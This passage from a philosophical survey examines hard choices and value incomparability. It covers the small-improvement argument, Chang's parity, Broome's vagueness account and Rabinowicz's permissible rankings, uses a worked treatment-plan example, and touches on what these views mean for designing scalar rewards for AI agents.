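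Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested how often people make these judgements. They asked 99 people to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist, and 42 answered that neither was better. When the researchers added two extra holidays to the legal career, 33 of the 42 still said neither was better. A second group compared careers at two similar law firms. Of those who had called the firms level, only about 10 per cent still did so once one firm offered the extra holidays, and 85 per cent chose that firm. People treated the two kinds of choice differently, as philosophers had predicted.

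The full pattern was less common. Of the 33 people who twice said that neither career was better, only 20 (61 per cent) also said that a legal career with the holidays was better than one without. Those 20 were about a fifth of everyone who saw the lawyer and the artist. In a similar study on going out with friends or doing sports, 71 per cent of those who twice said that neither was better completed the pattern.

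Messerli and Reuter doubt that ignorance explains their results. People know fairly well what an evening with friends is like, and the researchers find it implausible that so many would still fail to detect their own preference once one option had improved. But one dollar or two holidays may be too little to overcome a large uncertainty. The answers on offer were also only "better", "worse" and "neither better nor worse". Somebody who couldn't tell had no way to say so, and would probably have picked the last. The survey therefore can't separate people who judge that neither option is better from people who have simply failed to find a better one. (A different doubt, which Espinoza raised in *The small improvement argument* (2008), is that the argument can't distinguish incomparable options from ones whose relation is indeterminate.)

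### Reasons that don't add up

Gustafsson and Espinoza argue in *Conflicting reasons in the small-improvement argument* (2010) that although there may be reasons to believe each premise, these reasons conflict, so they don't support believing all the premises together. The version of the argument they criticise is meant to refute the view that rationality requires a person, given any two options, either to prefer one or to be indifferent between them.

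Such a conflict could arise if someone denied that two extra holidays make law better than art, on the grounds that two holidays are too trivial to count. If they are too trivial to count, it's hard to see why they would make one legal career better than another, so the reason for accepting one premise is also a reason for doubting the other. As Messerli and Reuter suggest, this may have happened with the 13 people in the survey who saw no improvement in the extra holidays.

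Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that modifying one of the premises avoids the conflict. Choosing an improvement that nobody could call trivial also helps. Two dollops of cream and some cinnamon definitely make the pie tastier. If we still deny that it is tastier than the sorbet, the reason is that adding cream doesn't settle how sweet and warm compares with tart and cold, not that the change is too slight. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* goes further and considers versions with huge improvements as a more promising route to incomparability. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid examples that rely on a few cents or a dollar, but it doesn't seem to defeat the argument in general.

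### Giving up transitivity instead

The proof of the fourth premise assumed transitivity, and Raleigh thinks defenders of the argument have not taken this assumption seriously enough. He reverses the argument by keeping the three judgements about the case and assuming completeness instead. Since neither A nor B is better, they must then be equally good. A+ is better than A, so transitivity would make it better than B, but it isn't. The judgements therefore show that completeness and transitivity can't both hold, and we need some other reason to decide which one to give up.

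Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, prove exactly how much transitivity the argument needs: if one option is better than a second, and the second is equal to a third, then the first is better than the third. They also show that the argument can work with a change that makes A slightly worse or leaves it equally good, given a slightly different condition. Without such a condition, a complete ranking remains possible, in which A+ is better than A and B is equal to both. This ranking contains no cycle of betterness, and A+ and B are both best options because nothing is better than either.

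Most people would probably keep transitivity. Raleigh has a weak intuition that it is more central to rational choice than completeness is. Some philosophers disagree, notably those who think an option's value can depend on what we compare it with. But a designer who wants a scalar reward gains nothing by rejecting transitivity. The ordering of numbers is both complete and transitive, so it can't fit the three judgements whichever property we abandon.

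### A gap in someone's preferences

The argument can also be about preferences, as it was for de Sousa. Suppose the patient prefers neither A nor B to the other, prefers A+ to A, and does not prefer A+ to B. If the patient's preferences are transitive, the patient can't be indifferent between A and B, because then they would prefer A+ to B. This lack of both preference and indifference is called a preferential gap, and it means that the patient's preferences are incomplete.

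Ignorance about value is no objection to this version, because its premises only describe the patient's attitudes. They can be true even if Plan B is better and the patient has a gap because they haven't noticed. But this version supports only the weaker conclusion that this patient's preferences are incomplete, which is hardly surprising. To show that rationality doesn't require completeness, the argument needs the further premise that a rational person could have such preferences. Gustafsson (2022) argues that they could not. He defends every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness, with "money pumps", which are series of trades that leave an agent with less than it started with.

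The argument also depends on what counts as a preference. Economists commonly equate preferences with choices, and a patient who has to choose will choose something. If the patient chooses B over A, B over A+, and A+ over A, these choices fit a complete ranking with B at the top. To find evidence that the ranking is incomplete, an observer would need to see something more, such as the patient choosing A over B on another occasion, and even that could be a change of mind.

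The value version, if sound, establishes the stronger conclusion that neither A nor B is better and they are not equally good. Raz and de Sousa infer that such options are incomparable. Their inference also requires trichotomy, the thesis that if two options are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang rejects trichotomy and holds that the options are on a par. Derek Parfit, who applied the argument to two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize, called the novelist and the first poet "roughly equal". The argument's four premises are compatible with all three views.

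## Parity as a fourth way for options to compare

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that some pairs of options are comparable even though neither option is better and the two are not equally good, because they stand in a fourth relation, parity.

This can sound like a contradiction, since many philosophers use "incomparable" to mean that none of the usual three relations holds. Chang replies by imagining someone who recognises only "better" and "worse", and so concludes that two equally good options can't be compared. That person has overlooked a relation, and people who recognise only three may have done the same. Chang therefore defines comparability without listing the relations. Two options are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they are related, such as "better than", and not merely how they aren't, such as "not worse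 than".

This allows for a fourth relation, but Chang still needs a pair of options that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Her pair is Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creativity. She supposes that the small-improvement argument applies to them, so neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. The "chaining argument" is meant to show that they are comparable:

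1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, here a very bad sculptor, because Mozart is far more creative.
2. A chain of possible sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only slightly and in a single respect.
3. No step in the chain turns a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't.
4. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo.

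Since none of the usual three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some fourth relation must.

The third premise applies Chang's Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. Under this principle, between two items of very different kinds of value, "a small unidimensional difference cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability". A difference is unidimensional if the item gets better or worse in one relevant respect and stays the same in all the others, with no respects added or removed. The principle allows the relation between the items to change along the chain, and it does change somewhere, because Mozart is more creative than the sculptors near the bottom but not more creative than Michelangelo.

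Chang avoids assuming that comparability is transitive, though this would shorten the argument. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and Talentlessi with Michelangelo, so transitivity would make Mozart comparable with Michelangelo. But people who believe in incomparable options can reject transitivity. For example, two treatments might be incomparable with each other even though both are clearly better than no treatment.

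The second premise is open to question because many small changes can add up to a new kind of difference. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600. At some point the lawyer becomes rich, which may matter in its own right, and then the careers no longer differ in just one respect. Chang replies that this doesn't happen in every chain of small changes, and that her argument needs only one chain in which it doesn't.

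She also accepts that the step principle has exceptions. Suppose we can compare treatment plans only by calling one better when it is at least as good on both scales and better on one. Plan B scores 4 for length of life and 8 for independence, so it is better than a plan that scores 4 on both. If the second plan's score for length of life rises to 4.1, each plan is better on one scale, so this tiny change in one respect has made them incomparable.

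Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where we can balance one respect against another. This limit gives believers in incomparability a good reply. Talentlessi has so little of any creative gift that we can rank him below Mozart without much balancing. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can balance a great composer's gifts against a great sculptor's. Chang says that no general rule seems to make Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable, but the absence of a rule doesn't show that we can balance their gifts.

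### Pounds and heaps

The chaining argument also resembles a famous fallacy. Someone with £1 is not rich. If a person is not rich, one more pound won't make them rich. After enough steps, it follows that a millionaire is not rich. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek for "heap", because the traditional version is about grains of sand and a heap. The argument depends on a vague word, such as "rich" or "heap", that has no sharp boundary.

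Chang notices the resemblance and replies that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number gives another, so every number we reach by repeatedly adding one to zero is a natural number. She also suggests that "comparable", unlike "rich", doesn't come in degrees. But she spends most of her defence arguing that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative".

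Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) grants that last point for the sake of argument, but replies that vagueness could come in elsewhere. Perhaps Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, but the boundary between sculptors who are comparable with Mozart and those who aren't is blurred. Similarly, a millionaire is definitely rich, although there is no exact sum at which someone becomes rich. Each small step along the chain would then seem to make no difference to comparability, just as one extra pound seems to make no difference to whether someone is rich, and the step principle would be attractive but false.

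If the boundary between comparable and incomparable sculptors is sharp, the argument is not a heap paradox. But then one particular step does turn a comparable sculptor into an incomparable one. The step principle rules this out, so opponents who believe in a sharp boundary would have to abandon their view before they could accept it. The argument therefore either commits the heap fallacy or begs the question.

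Elson doesn't claim to have refuted parity. Millionaires are obviously rich, so we know that the argument about money goes wrong, but it isn't obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Still, the objection seems to show that the chaining argument isn't a proof. The step principle remains intuitive, but people who believe in incomparability can explain that intuition at least as well as Chang can.

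### A difference that favours neither option

Parity might still be the best description of such pairs, and *Hard Choices* explains what it would be. Chang asks whether the difference in value between two options favours one of them, and whether its size is greater than zero. Sorbet tastes better than mud, so the difference favours the sorbet and is greater than zero. If two options are equally good, the difference favours neither and is zero. If they are on a par, it also favours neither, but it is greater than zero. Incomparable options have no difference in value, not even a difference of zero.

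No ordinary number can represent a difference like this, because every number except zero is either positive or negative. Chang thinks numbers are the wrong model, since values have qualities as well as quantities. A thimbleful of sorbet gives less pleasure overall than a generous slice of pie, but a normal bowl of sorbet and a normal slice of pie are "in the same neighborhood". Their pleasures also differ greatly in quality, and she holds that these two conditions together are enough for parity.

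Two essays with a grade of B might meet both conditions if one is original but poorly developed and the other is well written but derivative. But one B essay can also be clearly better than another. *Hard Choices* answers that B is then too coarse a neighbourhood, and that finer grades such as B+ would separate the two. This limits the test's usefulness, because we may need to know that neither essay is better before we can tell that they are in the same neighbourhood.

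Parity also has different formal properties from the familiar relations:

| Relation | Favours one option | Size above zero | Symmetric | Holds between an option and itself | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On a par | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Parity is symmetric, so if A is on a par with B, B is on a par with A. It is irreflexive, so nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is exactly as good as itself. It is also not transitive. The patient's plan A is on a par with B, and B is on a par with A+, but A+ is better than A, so those two are not on a par. No symmetric and irreflexive relation can be transitive if it holds between any two things. Since A is on a par with B and B with A, transitivity would put A on a par with itself, which irreflexivity rules out.

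"Not worse than" also stops being transitive. A is not worse than B, and B is not worse than A+, but A is worse than A+. This undermines the seemingly safe rule that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and no worse in any other. Suppose a legal career pays more than a philosophical one, and the two are on a par in every other respect. According to *Hard Choices*, it doesn't follow that the legal career is better overall.

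### Approximate differences in value

A natural way to represent parity with numbers is to give each option a range of values instead of a single value. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed that one option is better than another only if its whole range is higher. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, shows why this fails. Suppose plan A is worth between 5 and 7, and plan B between 4 and 6. The ranges overlap, so neither is better. An improved version of A, called A+, is better than A only if its range starts above 7, which also puts it above B's whole range. So any improvement that makes A+ better than A also makes it better than B.

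A more lenient rule compares the ends of the ranges. One option is better if both ends of its range are at least as high as the other's and the ranges differ. Two options are on a par if one range lies strictly inside the other. This rule can handle the treatment plans. Chang proves that, given some plausible conditions, it is the only rule for ranges that allows parity, but she also finds a case it can't handle.

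Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are all on a par in taste. Their ranges must fit inside one another, for instance 2 to 8 for apple, 3 to 7 for orange and 4 to 6 for pineapple. If a mixture of apple and pineapple is better than either alone, its range must start at 4 or higher and end at 8 or higher, so the mixture is also better than orange. But someone could easily prefer the mixture to both its ingredients without preferring it to orange juice.

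The philosopher Kit Fine, in *A Numerical Model for Parity and Imprecision*, builds on Chang's work but assigns each pair of options an approximate difference in value, without assigning the options themselves any values, even approximate ones.

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from Fine. Suppose A+ is better than A by 0.25 points, and the difference between A and B ranges from 1 point in B's favour to 1 point in A's favour. The difference between A+ and B then ranges from 0.75 points in B's favour to 1.25 points in A+'s favour. Each range includes differences in favour of either plan, so A and A+ are both on a par with B, even though A+ is better than A. If a new drug instead improved A by 1.5 points, the improved plan would be better than B, because the difference would range from 0.5 to 2.5 points in its favour.

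The juice example isn't a problem either. The mixture can be 1 to 3 points better than either apple or pineapple, and anywhere from 2 points worse to 2 points better than orange.

Fine denies that such a range can always be read as a list of candidates for the exact difference, because sometimes no underlying set of exact values exists. That reading works for the treatment plans, where a set of exact scales, one for each possible gap between A and B, gives the same results. But even where such a set exists, Fine thinks it is not useful for working out how to resolve a case of parity.

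### Coins, commitments and drifting

If two plans are equally good, the patient can sensibly toss a coin. But *Hard Choices* claims that tossing a coin between two careers on a par would be "intrinsically irrational". This claim concerns only the merits of the options, so it still allows for a coin toss in an emergency when there is no time for anything else.

Chang had earlier contrasted hard comparisons with borderline cases of vague words. Suppose Jack and Jill each have to classify a man with thinning hair as bald or not bald. They may as well toss coins, and if the coins land differently, Jack and Jill don't really disagree. But if they give different answers about whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than making people very happy, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments.

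The example doesn't fit parity very well, because if the two acts are on a par, keeping the promise is not morally better and "not better" is the right answer. A coin flip can't determine how two options compare, but it might still be a reasonable way to choose between them, since a patient who accepts that neither plan is better still has to pick one.

Chang thinks the patient can do more than pick. *Hard Choices* separates reasons by their source. Given reasons come from facts outside the will, such as how long a treatment lets someone live or how well it would satisfy their desires. Will-based reasons come from the person's commitment. When the given reasons are on a par, they "run out", in Chang's phrase, and the person may commit to some feature of one option. If the patient commits to independence, which was already a given reason to choose plan B, it becomes a will-based reason as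 well, and the patient may then have most reason to choose B.

A commitment of this kind differs from a promise in that nobody else has to accept it, and the person who made it can withdraw it a moment later. Will-based reasons can decide a choice only where given reasons do not settle it, so an act of will cannot give anyone a good reason to commit murder.

A person can instead drift, which means choosing an option intentionally but without committing to any feature of it, perhaps because it is the safest choice or would please their parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, since it doesn't go against the given reasons. But if drifting is rational, it is hard to see why tossing a coin would not be. Chang might reply that tossing a coin treats the options as equally good, but people can toss one just to get a decision made, without believing that the options are equal.

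### What parity adds to incomparability

Chang's account of commitment may not require parity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz also thinks choices of this kind let people exercise their will, and the economist Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified as long as no other option is better. By Sen's standard, the patient may choose either plan, whether the plans are on a par or incomparable.

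Chang disagrees, because she thinks a choice can be justified only by a positive relation between the options. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012), she argues that any plausible theory of practical reason must accept this. She adds that if hard choices were between incomparable options, people would be mistaken about what such choices are like. In *Hard Choices*, she calls selecting one incomparable option over another "plumping" and denies that it is an exercise of reason. But people choose careers and spouses as rational agents, and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to choose a particular one.

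If Chang is right about justified choice, this is a good argument for parity. But people who agree with Sen or Raz will reject her starting point. They can say that it is rational to choose one of two incomparable options for the reasons in its favour.

Chang also looks for a practical difference in series of choices. Suppose a doctor offers the patient A+ or B, and the patient takes B. The doctor then offers to swap B for A. The plans in each choice are on a par, but a patient who accepts the swap ends up with A after turning down A+, which was better. This couldn't happen if they were equally good. Chang concludes that when options are on a par, a person may choose either, but only subject to their other choices, so a patient who has chosen B over A+ may not then choose A over B. When options are incomparable, she thinks, reason gives no answer about which to choose.

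However, the same series can arise with incomparable options, as Chang acknowledges. A patient who considers the plans incomparable could also refuse to end up with a worse version of a plan they had turned down. That rule protects the patient whether or not the plans are on a par. A commitment to independence would protect them too, but only while they keep it, and drifters have not made one.

If parity and its rivals permit the same choices, it is hard to find evidence that favours one of them. Andersson and Herlitz (2022) conclude in *Classifying comparability problems in a way that matters* that the debate over whether parity or vagueness is the better explanation has reached an impasse.

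### Are these choices really hard?

Chang claims that parity is what makes hard choices hard. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou accepts that two options can fail to be equally good without either being better, but doubts that this makes the choice between them distinctively hard. Andreou argues that whatever difficulty there is in doing justice to both goods can also arise when we can rank the options, even if ranking them lets us give each good its proper weight. Someone may rightly prefer a new friend's birthday party to a fascinating lecture and still feel the loss of the lecture. Andreou adds that people can sometimes overcome the difficulty by choosing well over time, as when someone torn between pie and cake has pie today and cake tomorrow.

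Chang can accept some of this, because she uses "hard" to describe the structure of a choice, not how it feels. In *Hard Choices*, even choosing a hairstyle or a toaster oven can be hard in her sense. She also allows that choices can be hard in other ways, such as having to cut off an arm to save your own life. But then the struggle people feel over a choice is weak evidence that the options are on a par.

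## Ignorance, vagueness and permissible rankings as rival explanations

A fourth basic relation is only one explanation of why a slightly improved plan A may still not be better than plan B. The patient may not know which plan is better, or the word "better" may be vague. It might also be that the plans can't be compared at all, or that the patient may permissibly rank them either way.

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), John Broome keeps one option fixed and orders versions of the other from worst to best. Here, plan B stays fixed at 4 for length of life and 8 for independence, while the versions of plan A all score 4 for independence and range from 4 to 10 for length of life. B is better than the version that scores 4 for length of life, and we can suppose that the extra years make the version that scores 10 better than B. Plans A and A+ lie in a zone between, where the patient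 can't rank them against B. The rival explanations disagree about what is true in that zone.

Suppose that three weights for length of life seem reasonable, with independence getting the rest:

| Weight on length | A | A+ | B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5.8 | 6.025 | 6.2 | B, A+, A |
| 0.50 | 6 | 6.25 | 6 | A+, then A and B level |
| 0.55 | 6.2 | 6.475 | 5.8 | A+, A, B |

On all three weights, B beats any version of A that scores below about 7.3 for length of life and loses to any version that scores above about 8.9. Between those scores, which option wins depends on the weight used.

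### One right answer that nobody can see

Epistemicists think that a single weight is correct but that people don't know which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Paul Forrester's 2022 defence of this view. Donald Regan also thinks that all goods can be ranked, and the encyclopedia lists him among those who argue that this follows from the concepts involved.

The best argument for epistemicism is that it needs less unexplained structure. On this view, the line has one turning point, where the two plans are equally good. If there is a zone in which neither plan is better, the line has two turning points, one where B stops being better and another where the version of A starts to be better, and someone has to explain why each falls where it does. Epistemicists can explain the apparent zone and its blurred edges by our limited ability to tell how things compare.

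It is hard to believe, though, that an exact turning point always exists. Chang doubts that there is a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary would make a career in banking better than one in interior design. Broome has the same doubt about colours. He compares a reddish-purple patch with a line of patches that runs from red through orange to yellow. Nobody can detect a sharp point at which the patches in the line stop being redder than the purple one, and Broome doesn't believe that redness has undetectable boundaries. Epistemicists about vagueness accept such boundaries even for words like "bald", so this argument won't persuade them. But most philosophers find epistemicism hard to accept, and Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls it a minority view about hard choices.

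If epistemicism is right, exactly one utility function is true, which suggests representing uncertainty about which one it is with a probability distribution. If the patient thinks the three weights are equally likely, the expected scores are 6 for A, 6 for B and 6.25 for A+. An agent that maximises expected score therefore ranks A+ above B, despite a one-in-three chance that B is better.

### Borderline cases of "better"

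Broome thinks "better than" has borderline cases, just as "rich" and "bald" do. He uses a popular account of vagueness, supervaluation, which treats a vague word as having many precise versions, called "sharpenings". A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

The three rows of the table can be treated as the sharpenings of "better". "A+ is better than A" is true in every row, so it is true. "A+ is better than B" is true in two rows and false in one, so it is neither true nor false. But in every row, A+ is better than B, worse than B or equally good. So it is true that one of these three usual relations holds, although no claim that a particular one holds is true.

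The small-improvement argument then fails because it relies on two judgements that are not both true on any sharpening. The judgement that neither A nor B is better is true only in the middle row, and the judgement that A+ is not better than B is true only in the top row. Each may be tempting because it is true on some sharpening.

The vagueness explanation needs few new assumptions because nearly everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues that vagueness accounts for most of the puzzling features of these cases. Broome went further in 1997 and tried to show that vagueness rules out the alternatives.

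### The collapsing principle

Chang and Raz both believe that for some pairs of options, it is definitely true that neither is better and that they are not equally good. Broome argues against this determinate zone using his "collapsing principle": if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He intends the principle to cover other comparatives too, such as "redder".

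Suppose that the line of treatment plans has a determinate zone. The argument runs as follows:

1. The top edge of the zone is presumably blurred. So there is some version of plan A, call it A*, for which "A* is better than B" is neither true nor false.
2. It is false that B is better than A*, because B is not better than anything in the zone or above it.
3. By the collapsing principle, A* is better than B.
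4. But then "A* is better than B" is true, which contradicts the first step.

The top edge must therefore be sharp, and so must the bottom edge, by the same reasoning. If there is a determinate zone, "better than B" isn't vague anywhere along the line. Broome finds that incredible, so he denies that such a zone exists.

Broome defends the principle with an example about Canberra, where each new suburb is named after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have a suburb. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye, and it is false that Wye is greater but neither true nor false that Exe is greater. It would be quite wrong to name the suburb after Wye, and Broome thinks this could be so plain only if Exe were the greater Australian. But Exe may be the safer choice, since no sharpening makes Wye greater and some may make Exe greater. That would be a good enough reason to choose Exe, even if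 it isn't true that Exe is greater.

Erik Carlson objected in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) that the collapsing principle is dubious, which makes Broome's argument unconvincing. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, added a counterexample. Someone choosing a holiday thinks that any large country is better than any country that isn't large, and that size makes no other difference. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So it is false that Ireland is better than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is better, which can be true only if France is large. Comparing France with China in the same way would show that France is not large.

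In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), Broome accepts Elson's counterexample. A weaker principle, which concludes only that x is either better than y or equally good, survives the counterexample and would still exclude a determinate zone. But Broome agrees with Carlson, who discussed this version in *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (2013), that there is little independent reason to believe it. Broome still finds the original principle attractive for ordinary comparatives, because Elson's example is so contrived. The original principle therefore remains some evidence against a determinate zone, but it no longer proves that there isn't one.

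Broome's other formal argument is about gradation. As we move up the line, it seems to become more nearly true that the version of A is better than B. Sharpenings can explain this, since A is better than B in one row of the table and A+ is better than B in two. In a determinate zone, however, it is simply false that any version is better than B. Broome allows that someone could add gradation to such a zone by other means.

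### Settling the matter by stipulation

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), Chang replies to the vagueness view by developing her contrast between hard comparisons and borderline cases of baldness. She argues that a stipulation can settle whether a borderline man is bald, but stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design leaves open how the two careers compare. She thinks the stakes don't explain this difference, because a primary school teacher who arbitrarily declares one of two very different finger paintings more beautiful also leaves the question open, even if nobody much cares about the answer.

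A defender of vagueness could say that evaluative words are special, because people can always keep arguing about them. Chang answers that this would be a new phenomenon, and that calling it vagueness would no longer explain why the choice is hard.

Chang's claim that stipulation settles borderline cases is the weaker half of her contrast. Zeller (2025), in *Against metaphysics by fiat*, argues that it doesn't settle borderline cases of baldness. A borderline bald man resembles bald men in some ways and men who aren't bald in others, and both resemblances remain after a ruling. A referee can declare that a ball on the line counts as a goal, but nobody has that authority over "bald". If Zeller is right, hard cases and borderline cases are alike in this respect, and Chang's argument doesn't count against vagueness as an explanation of hard cases.

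In his 2022 chapter, Broome argues that vagueness best explains what goes wrong when someone turns down an option and later takes a worse version of it, as the patient would by choosing B over A+ and then swapping B for A. In Broome's example, Sartre's student turns down a fairly safe route to England to stay with his mother, then leaves the next day by a more dangerous one. The chapter doesn't directly answer the point about stipulation.

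On every sharpening, the patient chose a worse plan at some point, with the first choice in the lower two rows of the table and with the second in the top row. Broome concludes that someone who chooses this way has definitely done something wrong, even if there is no fact about which choice was wrong. He argues that views with a determinate zone can't explain this, because on those views each choice, taken alone, is definitely permissible.

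Chang thinks that people who choose in this way may do nothing wrong. She argues that in hard choices people are free to change the direction of their lives, even if they lose something by it, though her earlier work on parity ruled out such a series of choices. Broome disagrees with her less than it seems, because he doesn't say that the student must stick to his first choice. If the student now regrets staying, leaving may be a reasonable way to correct that, and most of the fault may lie in the earlier choice. But Broome still thinks there was a fault somewhere, and a person who reconsiders carefully and ends up slightly worse off isn't obviously at fault.

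### No comparison at all

Raz takes the patient's judgements at face value. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) explains that, on his account, two options are incomparable when it is false that the first is better, false that it is worse and false that they are equally good. Raz also accepts that language is vague, but he thinks incomparability is distinct from vagueness. His view is appealing because it allows everything the patient believes to be true. It needs neither a hidden fact nor a fourth relation, and gives up only the assumption that any two options can be compared.

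Mathematically, the ranking is a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. Here it puts A+ above A but does not rank B against either.

The difficulty is to explain why the gaps occur where they do. The simplest partial order ranks one plan above another only if it is at least as good on both scales and better on one. Under that rule, B would be incomparable with every version of A that scores above 4 for length of life, however long a life it offered. Broome makes a similar objection to people who say that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. They can't say that a piece of good fortune would do more good if it went to someone in severe poverty than if it went to someone who would barely benefit.

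Defenders of incomparability therefore need to allow some trade-offs. The economist Amartya Sen uses a range of weights and ranks one option above another when it comes out higher under every weight in the range. The three weights in the table give exactly the partial order above. But Broome points out that Sen's method is very close to the vagueness view, with each weight as a sharpening. Raz thinks it is false that A+ is better than B, while Sen's method doesn't require Sen to say that.

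A partial order also leaves out information. A beats B under one weight and A+ beats B under two, but both are unranked against B in the partial order.

### Permission to prefer either

Wlodek Rabinowicz keeps the word "parity" but analyses it in terms of preferences. On his view, A+ is better than A if people ought to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. The rows of the table are then rankings that a reasonable person may have. All of them put A+ above A, so preferring A to A+ would be a mistake, but it is permissible to prefer B to A+ or A+ to B.

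The permissible-rankings account explains why two well-informed patients can choose different plans and both be right. It also defines parity in familiar terms, using only ordinary preferences and the difference between what is required and what is permitted. Someone can prefer the first option, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no view, and any combination of these four attitudes may be permissible as long as at least one is. The account therefore allows other relations besides parity, giving the 15 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. In one of them, having no view is the only permissible attitude, which looks much like Raz's incomparability.

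The weak point in Rabinowicz's account is the source of the permissions. Rabinowicz assumes that a permissible ranking can't be circular, and Broome asks why not. The reason can't be that betterness is never circular, because Rabinowicz defines betterness by permissible preferences. It could be that circular preferences lead people to trade their way to something worse, but that is the outcome Broome wanted explained. If preferring one thing just means favouring it more, preferences can't be circular at any one time, but people can still change their minds. A patient may follow the top row when choosing B over A+ and the bottom row when swapping B for A, so that each choice fits a permissible ranking but no single ranking fits both.

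Vagueness and permissible rankings can also coexist. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz doubts Broome's claim that vagueness rules out the alternatives, and shows how to add vagueness to a model that allows them.

### Almost better

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, add the gradation that Broome found missing. They measure how close one option comes to being better than another by the proportion of permissible rankings that place it higher. In the table, A+ is above B in two of the three rankings, and A is above B in only one. They call an option "almost better" than another if nearly all the permissible rankings place it higher.

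They illustrate the idea by comparing geniuses. It may be impossible to rank Einstein against Bach, but it is a little easier to rank Einstein above Chopin, easier still to rank him above Schumann, and very easy to rank him above Salieri.

"Better than" is transitive on their account, but "almost better than" isn't. Suppose that there are four options and three permissible rankings, each listed from best to worst:

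- Ranking 1: 3, 2, 1, 4
- Ranking 2: 2, 1, 4, 3
- Ranking 3: 1, 4, 3, 2

Option 2 beats option 1 in two of the three rankings. Option 3 beats option 2 in two, and option 4 beats option 3 in two. Yet option 1 beats option 4 in all three. An agent that accepted every swap with a two-thirds majority would go from option 1 to option 4, which is definitely worse.

Demanding a larger majority doesn't remove the problem. With n options, the same construction gives each step a majority of (n − 2)/(n − 1). With 101 options, each step has the support of 99 of the 100 rankings, yet all 100 put the last option below the first.

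Such rankings needn't be strange. Imagine four populations, each larger than the one before. People in the first spend their lives listening to Bach, in the second to Strauss, in the third to Kenny G and in the fourth to the local army band. Everyone agrees that more listeners can make up for slightly worse music, but that no number of listeners makes up for the drop from music to muzak. They disagree only about where that drop occurs. Someone who thinks that only the army band is muzak has ranking 1, and someone who thinks that everything after Bach is muzak has ranking 3.

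Hájek and Rabinowicz apply this to an argument of Parfit's. It starts with a population of excellent lives and moves, through a series of apparent improvements, to a vast population of lives barely worth living. The conclusion is that the last population is better than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that some steps are only almost improvements. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider degrees a step forward, but argue that using them to avoid Parfit's conclusion has serious drawbacks.

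One drawback of counting rankings is that the result can depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose every weight from 0.45 to 0.55 is permissible. Leaving out exact ties, these weights produce three rankings of A, A+ and B, and A+ is above B in two of them. If plan C from the earlier example is added, which scores 10 for length and 3 for independence, the same weights produce four rankings, and A+ is still above B in two. The share of rankings that favor A+ over B falls from two thirds to half, although neither plan has changed. Measuring the range of weights would avoid this, but somebody would then have to decide how much each part of the range should count.

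### The same functions with different meanings

The rivals can all start from the three weights in the table and still disagree about whether A+ is better than B:

| Explanation | Mathematical object | "A+ is better than B" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Probability distribution over one true utility function | True or false, but unknown |
| Vagueness | Set of sharpenings | Neither true nor false |
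| Incomparability | Partial order | False |
| Permissible rankings | Set of permissible rankings | False |

If the problem is ignorance, the patient should look for more information or better judgement about how much independence matters. On this explanation, there is one correct reward function, and a designer who picks the wrong weight has made a mistake that evidence might in principle reveal. Even if the designer never gets that evidence, they can still assign a probability to each candidate reward function and take the weighted average.

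On the other three views, there is no correct weight to find. More information can still help the patient learn what each plan would be like, and it may show that one of them is better. But once the patient knows everything relevant, further research won't single out one row of the table.

Vagueness and permissible rankings are the easiest to confuse, because both can use the same set of functions. Hájek and Rabinowicz note the resemblance to supervaluation. But a sharpening is a way to make the word "better" precise, while a permissible ranking is a set of preferences that someone may permissibly have.

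The difference matters when a patient chooses B over A+. If the rows are sharpenings, it is neither true nor false that the choice was permissible, since B is the worse plan in two rows. If they are permissible rankings, the choice was definitely permissible, because the top row is a reasonable way to rank the plans. If a designer bases an agent's reward on the top row, then on the vagueness view the designer has picked one precise meaning for a word that has several. On Rabinowicz's view, the agent has preferences that a reasonable person could share, but its reward places B above A+ even though neither plan is better.

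## Whether an incomplete ranking rules out scalar reward

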